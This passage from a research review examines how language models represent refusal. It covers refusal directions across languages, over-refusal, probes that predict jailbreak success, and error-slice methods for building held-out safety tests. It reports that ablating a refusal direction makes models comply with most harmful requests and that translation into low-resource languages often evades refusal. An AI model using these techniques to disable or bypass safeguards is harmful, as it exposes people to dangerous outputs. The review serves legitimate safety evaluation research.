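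The category-specific directions also had different effects on behaviour. Park and colleagues asked models whether harmless instructions could cause harm, and separately measured whether the models refused them. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the direction for hate, harassment and violence increased judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of the instructions. The direction for illegal activity increased judgements of harm by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%. Directions with a larger effect on judgements of harm usually had a larger effect on refusal too, but these exceptions show that a large effect on one doesn't guarantee a large effect on the other.

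Distances can also mostly reflect features unrelated to refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that prompts cluster mainly by task in the middle layers of its models, and that mistaken refusals differ from ordinary answers by only a small shift within each task's cluster.

### When transfer depends on the order

Cosine similarity is also limited as a guide to held-out tests because it is symmetric, while generalization may not be. Son and colleagues trained probes to distinguish either safety refusals or knowledge refusals from their controls, then tested each probe on the other kind of refusal. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. A single distance between the two groups could not represent this gap,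 although part of it could come from the probes' thresholds rather than their directions.

Their fine-tuning results come closer to measuring carry-over. To choose models for the main study, the researchers trained some versions on only one kind of refusal. Safety training increased refusal of trivia questions by 15 percentage points in Llama and Qwen and by 30 in Gemma. Knowledge training increased refusal of one set of harmful requests by 10 to 13 points. The models also answered fewer trivia questions correctly after safety training, so some of the apparent carry-over was general caution.

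## Language as a test of a named category

Translation is a convenient way to test whether a named category matches one internal change, because a prompt's language is easy to identify and researchers can put the same requests into every language. Several studies have found a refusal direction that works across many languages, but in some languages harmful requests barely activate it. Languages can therefore be grouped by their activations, and these groups behave differently. However, refusal rates give nearly the same groups and are much easier to collect, so activations are only worth collecting if they provide information that refusal rates don't.

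### One direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They gave 572 harmful requests per language to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and measured the compliance rate, the share of requests that the model didn't refuse, according to an automatic judge. Across the three models, the rate ranged from 0.4% to 9.6% in English and from 56.6% to 82.9% in Yoruba. No other language exceeded 30% in any model.

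The researchers computed a refusal direction for each language from tokens after the user's instruction. Ablating the English direction made the models comply with most harmful requests in every language. Ablating the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in the languages where the models normally refused. The directions were also close to parallel. Yoruba was again the exception, and its direction transferred poorly to most other languages.

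Some of this agreement may come from how the researchers chose the prompts. Before computing each direction, they dropped harmful prompts that the model seemed unlikely to refuse. The result shows that the model's internal activations are similar when it refuses a request in German or in Thai. It shows less about translated requests that the model answers, which matter more for a safety test.

Wang and colleagues used silhouette scores to measure how well harmful and harmless prompts separate within each language. English scored 0.31 to 0.50, while German, Thai and Chinese scored 0.20 to 0.29. In the plots, harmful requests that got past refusal lay between the refused requests and the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that translated requests succeed because of this weak separation, even though the refusal direction is shared across languages.

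However, the scores don't closely track refusal. In Llama, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.317 versus 0.218), yet the model complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Yoruba also scored higher in Qwen. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score even when the cluster is close to the harmless prompts.

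### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that study with clearly scarce data and language tools, so its results could have been peculiar to Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three more languages:

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
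|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Ivanova then ablated the directions from English and the three new languages, testing each direction on all four. High starting rates complicate the comparison, because compliance in Tajik can rise by only 8 points. Ivanova therefore divided each change by the room left for it:

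$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}.$$

Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%. That is only 7 points, but it is 89% of the available room, so $\Delta$ is 0.89. The published compliance rates give these values for all the pairs:

| Source of the direction | Effect on English | Effect on Belarusian | Effect on Bashkir | Effect on Tajik |
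|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction has a large effect on Bashkir, but the Bashkir direction has almost no effect on English. Transfer was also asymmetric between the safety and knowledge refusals that Son and colleagues studied.

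Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably change refusal in any of the languages. That seems too strong for Tajik, whose direction produced 63% of the possible increase in compliance in Belarusian and 30% in English. The correction also magnifies small changes when compliance starts high, so the Belarusian direction's 0.13 on Bashkir is a rise of only 1.6 points. Ablating Bashkir's own "refusal direction" made the model refuse more often in Bashkir (the −1.30 is a fall in compliance of about 16 points), so that direction doesn't mainly represent refusal.

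Adding the English direction also had uneven effects, cutting compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

The choice of layer may explain part of Bashkir's result. At layer 30, where Ivanova compared the languages, the Bashkir and English directions were almost at right angles. Bashkir's refusal signal was most similar to English's around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's around layers 20 to 25. A grouping based on layer 30 would separate Bashkir from English, while one based on a later layer might not. Another possible reason is that the method needs examples of refusal, and the model refused few requests in either language.

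The study covers one model and uses machine-translated prompts. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

### Do refusal rates give the same groups?

The five languages fall in the same order by refusal rate as by silhouette score, except that Bashkir and Tajik swap places. Ivanova defined the groups (aligned, partially aligned and strongly misaligned) from compliance rates, then found that the geometry broadly agreed. Neither Ivanova nor Wang and colleagues clustered the languages by their activations. An auditor can measure refusal rates without accessing a model's internals or choosing a layer or token.

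Researchers can also use refusal rates to correct a poorly chosen named category. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) sorted 18 languages into four tiers by available training text and tested them in several forms, including plain translation and mixtures with English. Refusal dropped sharply between the second and third tiers. In Llama 3.1 8B, 75% of the combinations of language and form were mostly refused in the second tier, compared with 31% in the third. Swahili was in the third tier, but its harmful and harmless prompts separated much less clearly in the activations than those of its neighbours. Its refusal rate was also unusually low, so either measure shows that it doesn't fit its tier.

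The case for grouping by activations is stronger when two languages have similar refusal rates. Bashkir and Tajik had similar compliance rates (87.9% and 92.0%), but their directions had little or no useful effect on each other. Their refusal signals were also most similar to English's at different depths, and only the Tajik direction had a large effect on Belarusian. If safety training followed the same pattern, training on Tajik might do little for Bashkir, and a tester who grouped the two by compliance rate and held out both would miss this.

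*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) suggests that this problem is more general. It identified the neurons most involved in safety for each language and measured how much these sets overlapped. The overlap was high among languages with plenty of training text. The sets for languages with little training text overlapped less, both with those of the first group and with one another. The category "low-resource languages" may therefore combine separate cases that happen to have similar refusal rates.

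Activations can also suggest groups among languages in which models usually refuse. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese shared an unusually large number of safety-related features in a Qwen model. These languages come from five families and use several scripts. Refusal rates wouldn't suggest this group either, since Qwen 2.5 7B's compliance rates in Arabic, Russian and Chinese were similar to those in six European languages in tests by Wang and colleagues. But it is unclear whether safety training carries over especially well within the group.

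Grouping by text alone takes little compute and is another baseline that grouping by activations should beat. *CREST* (2025) clustered 100 languages using embeddings from a separate program, to help a safety filter work in languages it wasn't trained on. One cluster contained mostly Romance languages.

Refusal rates have two further weaknesses. First, a model may fail to refuse because it can't write a coherent answer. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), in which native speakers labelled the responses, warns that counting every non-refusal as harmful compliance exaggerates the risk. Reading the responses solves much of this problem without using activations.

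Second, refusal rates can't distinguish between languages once a model refuses about equally in all of them. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an earlier multilingual test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe responses was 17.4 percentage points higher in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in the high-resource languages, while the rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were slightly lower in those three languages. Gaps may remain in rarer languages. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English and 35% to 55% in four West African languages, though with only 14 prompts per language. Where the gap has closed, activations might still show which languages depend on separate mechanisms, but detailed internal studies have so far mostly used small models that still have the gap.

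### Unrecognized harm or untriggered refusal

A model with a low refusal rate may have failed to recognize the harm, or recognized it and still not refused. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish these failures, but the harmfulness and refusal signals described earlier can help.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. A harmfulness direction computed from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages. The separation score was above 0.85 for most languages, where guessing would score 0.5.

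However, the harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower values along this direction. Suppose a model refuses any request with a value above 5. In English, a harmful request has a value of 8 and a harmless one has a value of 2. In Amharic, the values are 4 and 1. The harmful request still ranks higher in Amharic, but the model refuses neither. In the real models, adding more of the direction restored many refusals, which supports this explanation.

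Aziz and colleagues then trained a classifier on the activations and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. They added the harmfulness direction whenever the classifier flagged a prompt. Refusal of harmful requests in these languages rose to 67.2%. The remaining failures differed between models in a way that refusal rates alone wouldn't show. In Gemma, 94% were prompts that the classifier missed, while in Qwen, 68% were prompts that it flagged but the model still didn't refuse.

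The classifier also provides a rough test of whether low-resource languages belong together. In Gemma, adjusting it with examples from one low-resource language gave average scores of 0.912 on that language and 0.908 on the others. In Llama, the scores were 0.804 and 0.628. Low-resource languages therefore behaved much more like a single group in Gemma than in Llama, at least for detecting harm.

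Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, dispute the claim that the harmfulness signal survives translation. They argue that ordinary harmless instructions are too easy to distinguish from harmful requests because the wording is so different. When they used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the score of a probe trained on English fell only from 1.000 to 0.993 in French on Qwen 2.5 7B. In Amharic it fell from 0.977 to 0.561, close to guessing.

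Bad translation doesn't seem to fully explain the drops in the probe's score. Telugu and Vietnamese prompts were about equally close to the originals after translation back into English, but the score fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Languages whose words split into more tokens tended to have larger drops, although nine languages are too few to separate this effect from that of the amount of training text.

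A probe trained on English can also fail because another language represents harm along a different direction. Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, using harmful and harmless prompts matched in structure and length. These probes scored at least 0.85 in the first three tiers. Those tiers include Swahili, on which Balani and Panda's English probe scored 0.786 for Qwen. In the fourth and lowest tier, scores for Yoruba and Zulu were close to chance in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues infer that models usually represent harm in third-tier languages without triggering refusal, but can fail to represent it at all in some fourth-tier languages.

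The amount of signal shared across languages also varies. In one multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found that harm directions for English and five Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of about 0.90 in a middle layer. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared harmful and harmless prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts usually contained less than 10% of the English refusal direction, but for Swahili in Llama it contained 27%. The figures from this second paper come only from layer 16, so they may not capture a signal that appears at another depth, as Bashkir's did.

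The dispute over recognition is hard to settle with current measurements because Aziz and colleagues, Balani and Panda, and Ifebi and colleagues all use activations from the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that activations there mainly reflect refusal, so a weak signal could mean that the model represented the harm at an earlier token but didn't move toward refusal. A better test would be to train a separate probe for each language at the last token of the user's own text, using harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones.

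## Whether internal groups and features predict failures on new cases

A grouping helps with safety testing only if it predicts failures on requests that weren't used to build it. The evidence is mixed. Probes that predict which jailbreaks will succeed do much worse on a type of attack left out of their training. Features that cause a model's behaviour predict its errors better than other features do, but researchers have shown this on tasks that don't involve harmful requests. Researchers have also used clusters of activations to build very hard held-out tests for hate-speech classifiers. No published study appears to have built such tests for refusal training.

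### Predicting success on a new type of attack

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict, before the model answered, whether a jailbreak would succeed. They rewrote 300 harmful requests in each of 35 styles, for a total of 10,800 prompts including the originals. An automatic grader labelled each answer from five models as harmful or not. The main probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers.

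In one test, the researchers mixed equal numbers of successes and failures from all the attack types, then trained on 80% of the prompts and tested on the rest. In another, they took the ten most successful attacks and left out one at a time. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes in both tests, and of a small neural network in the second:

| Model | Known attacks, linear | Left-out attack, linear | Left-out attack, neural network |
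|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 47% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 62% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 64% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 41% | 51% |

Results varied a lot around these averages. In Llama 3.1, for example, the linear probe was more than 80% accurate on about a third of the left-out sets. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt, though they acknowledge that their probes may have missed shared features.

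Another possible reason for the drop is that the probes learned to recognize attack types. Suppose persona prompts succeed 80% of the time and encoded ones 5% of the time. A probe that only identifies the type would do well on known attacks but would have no basis for predicting whether a new one succeeds. Success rates did vary this much in some models. In Ministral, the median attack worked 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%. It would help to know whether the probes could separate successes from failures within a single attack type.

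The other possible reason is the probe's threshold. Most of the left-out sets contained 300 prompts, so they seem to have included every request in that form rather than a balanced sample. In Llama 3.2, the most effective attack succeeded only 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would have been at least 86% accurate. A probe trained on balanced data may predict success far too often on a set with so few successes, even if it ranks the successes above the failures. If it labelled every prompt a success, its accuracy would equal the attack success rate.

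*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) avoids this problem by using a measure based only on ranking, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its linear probes for attacks scored 0.95 to 0.99 on familiar data, but 0.01 to 0.08 on Japanese prompts, one of the worst cases. The probes had ranked those prompts almost exactly backwards, which a bad threshold can't explain. Some of the below-chance results in Kirch and colleagues may therefore be real reversals too.

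The probes transferred best on Ministral, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. Ministral also gave harmful answers to 36% of all prompts, compared with 5% to 12% for the other models, so it provided many more examples of such answers. Either difference could explain the better transfer.

Probes that detect harmful prompts, a related task, also do worse on new data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on datasets that the probes weren't trained on. This may be partly because probes learn where a prompt came from. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an early-layer probe scored 0.643 at separating harmful from harmless prompts in one benchmark, where 0.5 is guessing, but 0.866 at separating two collections of harmless prompts.

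Some detectors do generalize. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) studies attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. It left out each of four attack families in turn, and its detector still caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false alarms. The detector in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) usually lost little accuracy on jailbreaks with harmful goals it hadn't seen. But a safety test needs to predict whether an attack will work, which is harder than recognizing that a prompt is an attack.

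### How steering can transfer when prediction doesn't

These results seem to conflict with those of Ball and colleagues, who stopped most attacks of one type by subtracting the activation vector for another type. Both sets of results can be right if attacks weaken the same refusal signal in different ways. The results of Yu and colleagues don't rule this out.

Suppose the strength of a model's refusal signal is

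$$r = 10 - a - b,$$

and the model refuses when $r$ is above 5. Persona attacks raise the feature $a$, and style attacks raise the feature $b$. In persona prompts $a$ ranges from 3 to 7 and $b$ is 0, while in style prompts it is the other way round. Steering that adds 5 to $r$ stops every attack of both types, since the lowest value rises from 3 to 8. A probe trained on persona prompts can predict success perfectly from $a$, but $a$ is 0 in every style prompt and predicts nothing there.

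This explanation is incomplete. The shared signal $r$ would predict success for both attacks, so a probe that detected it should have transferred. Zhao and colleagues found that activations after the closing template tend to group by refusal, which makes it more surprising that the probes missed such a signal. Averaging over all layers may have mixed $r$ with features from earlier in the computation. The training method may also have favoured a feature like $a$ because it separated the training examples more cleanly.

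The second possibility follows from how classifiers weigh evidence. If $d$ is the difference between the average activations for successes and failures, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each set, a standard linear classifier uses the direction

$$w = \Sigma^{-1} d.$$

With two independent coordinates, this means dividing each part of $d$ by that coordinate's variance. If $d = (4, 1)$ and the variances are 16 and 0.25, then $w = (0.25, 4)$. The difference in averages lies mostly along the first coordinate, but the classifier gives the second 16 times as much weight because it varies much less within each set. If refusal depends on the first coordinate, adding $d$ will change the model's behaviour far more than adding a vector of the same length along $w$. If the second coordinate only reflects the formatting of the training attacks, the classifier will fail on new attacks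 that are formatted differently.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions between these two extremes in three models. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was never the best one for probing and was always closer to the difference in averages. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar difference when Llama 3.1 8B received conflicting instructions about format or wording. Steering with an averaged direction reached a peak score of 0.530. A direction that should have been best at separating the cases reached only 0.156 and made the model refuse or repeat itself.

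Neither of these studies tested jailbreaks. A direct check would compare how well the probe and each prompt's position along the refusal direction predict success on an attack type the probe hasn't seen. If the refusal direction predicted success better, the probes would probably have missed a shared signal. If both failed, the case for separate mechanisms would be stronger. Until someone runs this check, distinct groups of attacks remain possible despite the steering results, but the probe results aren't enough to establish them.

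### Features that cause the behaviour

If probes fail because they rely on incidental features, restricting them to features the model uses might help. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by predicting whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly on five tasks. They changed the prompts for each task in two ways that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as switching the currency symbol or adding distracting text.

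Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an account of how the model solves the task. In one task, the model must decide whether a price lies between two limits, so it needs intermediate results such as whether the price is above the lower limit. The researchers find the part of the activations that carries one of these results. For each new prompt, they copy that part into prompts the model has already answered correctly, without changing anything else, and check whether the answers change as the account predicts. If they do, the model probably computed that step correctly for the new prompt.

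If the rows of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular, have length one and span the relevant part of activation space, the edited activation is

$$h' = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,h_{\text{old}} + Q^{\top}Q\,h_{\text{new}}.$$

For example, if only the first of two coordinates matters, then copying from (5, 1) into (2, 7) gives (5, 7).

The researchers compared this method with the model's confidence in its own output and with probes at the last token of the prompt. On familiar prompts the probes did well, scoring 0.955 on the price task, where 0.5 is guessing. The table shows one of the two changes for each task, with the best of four confidence measures:

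| Task and change to the prompt | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing the right name, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded template | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

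Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings. Part of its advantage came from the causal features. On the name task, an ordinary probe trained on those features scored 0.806, while one trained on the last token scored 0.607.

The advantage was smaller when the researchers knew less about how the model solved the task. On the multiple-choice exam in its familiar form, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for confidence. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the questions, which share little beyond their format. Refusal probably resembles the exam more than the price task, because there are several candidate signals for it but no complete account of how a model decides whether to refuse a disguised request.

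A causal feature can also be a poor predictor. Huang and colleagues found early-layer features that strongly affected the answer but barely predicted whether it would be right, probably because the model computed them properly whether its answer was right or wrong. Similarly, a harmfulness signal may influence refusal without predicting which attacks succeed, since Zhao and colleagues found that it usually remained active in successful jailbreaks.

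The results still strengthen the case for grouping attacks by the features that must change to restore refusal. Kumar and Ahuja's method can identify these features. A test would compare how well these groups and groups based on whole activation vectors predict failures on left-out attacks.

### Groups of errors in image classifiers

Researchers have been finding groups of errors in image classifiers for longer. A classifier with high average accuracy may still fail on a particular kind of image, such as X-rays of a collapsed lung that don't show the drain used to treat it. A slice is a group of examples that share a property, and slice discovery means finding the slices where a model does badly, without using labels that identify those slices.

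An early method searched the model's own activations. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, looked for regions of the final hidden layer where errors were concentrated. With $x_i$ as the activation for example $i$ and $\ell_i$ as the size of the model's error, they chose a centre $\mu$ and a width parameter $\tau$ to maximize the weighted average error:

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}, \qquad k_i = \max\!\left(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\right).$$

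The search also required a minimum total weight, which stopped it from settling on a few bad examples. The method works on text too. In a classifier that labels product reviews as positive or negative, the first region it found contained Spanish reviews. The classifier had learned the task only from English sentences and consistently labelled the Spanish ones negative. Activations can therefore reveal a weakness in a language even when nobody has marked that language as a category.

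Defining such a region requires known errors, but once it is fixed, a tester can check whether a new example falls in it before seeing the model's output. The region therefore meets the fourth criterion for a shift axis, although it may still have the circularity problem.

Embeddings from a separate model are sometimes better than a model's own activations for finding the groups of inputs it fails on. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 test cases in which they knew in advance which group of images the classifier handled poorly. Their method represents each image with embeddings from a separate model trained to match images with text. It clusters the images using these embeddings, the true labels and the classifier's predictions, then searches a list of phrases for one that describes each cluster. It found the right group in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points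 more than earlier methods.

The comparison measured what share of the top ten examples in a discovered slice belonged to the true one. On ordinary photographs, the outside embeddings scored nearly 15 points higher than the trained classifier's own activations. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned a misleading shortcut, such as using the sky to recognize birds. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a model that relies on a shortcut is likely to represent it in its activations. By analogy, activations may be most useful for jailbreaks that exploit a cue the model has learned to rely on. If a request fails to trigger refusal because the model has rarely seen anything like it, text embeddings might identify the group just as well.

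Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, grouped errors by their causes in the training data. An influence function estimates how much the error on a test example $z$ would change if the training set had not included a particular example $z'$:

$$I(z',z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ shows how the error on one example responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and $H$ describes how the training error curves as they change. The method groups test examples that depend on the training data in similar ways, on the theory that the model gets them wrong for the same reason. It once grouped vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images that most hurt the model's performance on this group all showed clock hands, which look somewhat like snakes. People sorting the images by eye would probably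 have put the snakes and clocks in separate groups.

On the same benchmark, influence clustering beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and error type. For rare kinds of photograph, for example, it scored 0.65 and Domino scored 0.40. On a second, synthetic benchmark, it found more of the planted weaknesses than the best earlier method (91% vs. 85%), but its false discovery rate was about twice as high.

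Influence is the closest of these methods to the second criterion, whether safety training on one variant carries over to others. It estimates something similar from a single trained model, without a new training run for every variant. One drawback is that the data must already contain the kind of error the researcher wants to find, so the method can't anticipate a new kind of attack. Another is that it needs gradients for the model's parameters. The main photograph test used gradients for 8.9 million parameters, and chat models have billions.

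### Whether people can describe the groups

A developer who finds a group of failures usually wants to know what the examples have in common, so they can collect more of them or fix the problem. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people could work this out. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of errors. The students described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on.

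The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. By this standard, 73% of the descriptions were correct for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random samples. Only the difference between Domino and the random samples was statistically significant.

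Groups that looked more coherent were no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for errors. A group might contain many photographs in which the model missed a giraffe in shade, even if the model detects most giraffes in shade.

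Three students looked at each group from the two methods and described it. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

The same problems are likely with clusters of harmful requests. A tester might read the prompts in one cluster, notice that most are stories, and label it "fiction". To test the label, someone has to write new fictional prompts and check that they fall in the cluster and that the model fails on them at a similar rate. Otherwise the tester has replaced one set of untested named categories with another.

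Later work has applied slice discovery to language models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses sparse autoencoder features to find kinds of text on which two models perform differently. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) adds a person who confirms whether selected examples belong to a slice. The researchers used activations from Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset of toxic comments. Their best classifier identified one slice with 85.8% accuracy after seeing 250 labelled examples out of 12,504. Slices defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than those defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness. The researchers attribute this to shared vocabulary in the easier slices. People had defined all of these slices in advance, so the study shows that activations can recover named categories but not that they can improve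 on them.

### Training on some groups and testing on others

The most direct test of an activation-based grouping is to train a model on some of the groups and test it on the rest. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) did this in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, using four small language models that classify posts as hate speech. They fine-tuned each model on the task, recorded its final-layer activations for every post, and used k-means to divide the posts into between 3 and 50 clusters. They then assigned each cluster to either training or testing, with 10% of the posts in the test set and the same mix of labels in both sets. Finally, they trained models on the new training set.

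One method of choosing the test clusters picked whichever combination gave the right number of posts with each label, so the clusters could be scattered. The other started with the cluster furthest from the rest and added its neighbours, so the test set came from one connected region.

When posts from Reddit were split at random, the models scored about 82% on F1, which combines the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Scores fell substantially when the test posts came from scattered clusters, by amounts that varied between runs. They mostly fell to between 0% and 25% when the test posts came from the single distant region. On a second dataset, from Twitter and Gab, testing on a single distant region lowered scores to the level of guessing or below.

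The larger drop for the more distant region fits the third criterion, under which refusal should also fall as test variants get further from the training variants. On separate posts from the second dataset, models trained this way scored about as well as models trained on a random selection, so the training data wasn't simply worse.

Züfle and colleagues also looked for visible properties of the text that could explain the drops. On Reddit, the drops correlated most strongly with how much the training set underrepresented categories of hateful keywords (0.47). On the other dataset, they correlated most strongly with how many words the training and test sets shared (−0.51). No single property clearly explained the results on both datasets, so it would have been hard to build equally difficult tests from the text alone. This is probably the best evidence that grouping by activations can add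 something to named categories.

But the tests may have been hard partly because of how the researchers chose the examples. In one plot, the test posts lay between the regions for hateful and ordinary posts, where a classifier is most likely to be wrong anyway. Researchers could check this by training a model on a random selection of posts and testing it on the same kind of borderline examples. The clusters also had to come from models already fine-tuned to detect hate speech, because activations from before fine-tuning didn't produce such difficult tests. This is a problem for studying refusal, because researchers should measure distances before safety training, and these results suggest that the groups that matter may appear only after it.

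No one appears to have published the equivalent study for refusal, in which researchers would cluster variants of harmful requests by their activations, train a model to refuse some clusters and test it on the others. Some recent safety-training studies, such as *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, still hold out only individual requests. The hate-speech clusters contained both hateful and ordinary posts. A refusal study would likewise need harmless requests in every cluster, so that a model couldn't pass by refusing everything.

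## Whether groupings hold across models and layers

A shared benchmark works only if harmful-request variants fall into roughly the same groups in many models. The evidence that they do is indirect. In many models, activations for jailbreaks are separate from those for harmless prompts, and models with similar activations on ordinary prompts tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks. But these results don't show that variants form the same groups in different models. Groupings can also change from layer to layer within one model.

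### Why raw activations can't be compared

Two models may have activation vectors of different lengths, which can't be subtracted from each other. Even when the lengths match, the 500th number in one model's activation has no particular relation to the 500th number in the other's, because each model starts training from random values and many arrangements of the coordinates would work equally well.

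In the earlier worked example, the difference vectors for persona and style rules were (4, 1) and (4, 2). Suppose a second model represents every variant the same way but rotated by a quarter turn, so that these vectors become (−1, 4) and (−2, 4). The persona vectors from the two models then have a cosine similarity of 0, but persona and style rules still have a similarity of 0.98 within each model.

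Real models can differ in roughly this way. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) recorded activations for the same prompts in a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, and in Falcon-Mamba 7B, which doesn't use attention. They found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations and used it to transfer a harm probe from the transformer to Falcon-Mamba. On a difficult category of prompts left out of training, the transferred probe scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the transferred probe's score fell to 0.33.

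A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so this result suggests the two models arrange harmful and harmless prompts similarly. But a probe uses only one direction, and the models could arrange the variants differently along other directions.

### Comparing neighbours

Researchers can avoid the problem of coordinates by comparing which prompts lie close together in each model. The mutual nearest-neighbour measure lists the $k$ prompts most similar to prompt $i$ in model A and in model B, then calculates the share that appear in both lists:

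$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

The overall score is the average of $s_i$ over all prompts. Each list depends only on comparisons within one model, so rotating the vectors or changing their length makes no difference.

Suppose model A is the model from the worked example, and an invented model B puts the two framing variants close together and the two translations close together. With $k=1$, the lists are:

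| Variant | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Style rules | Style rules | Yes |
| Style rules | Rarely used language | Persona | No |
| Widely used language | Rarely used language | Rarely used language | Yes |
| Rarely used language | Style rules | Widely used language | No |

The score is 0.5, which is only a little better than chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated models would average $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ prompts, which is 0.33 here. With 25 variants and $k=5$, chance would be 0.21.

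Two models can agree on many nearest neighbours and still group the variants differently. Model B's groups match the "framing" and "language" labels from the worked example, so their adjusted Rand index with model A's groups is again 0, even though half the nearest neighbours match. A study of whether groups carry over should therefore report both the adjusted Rand index and the share of nearest neighbours that match.

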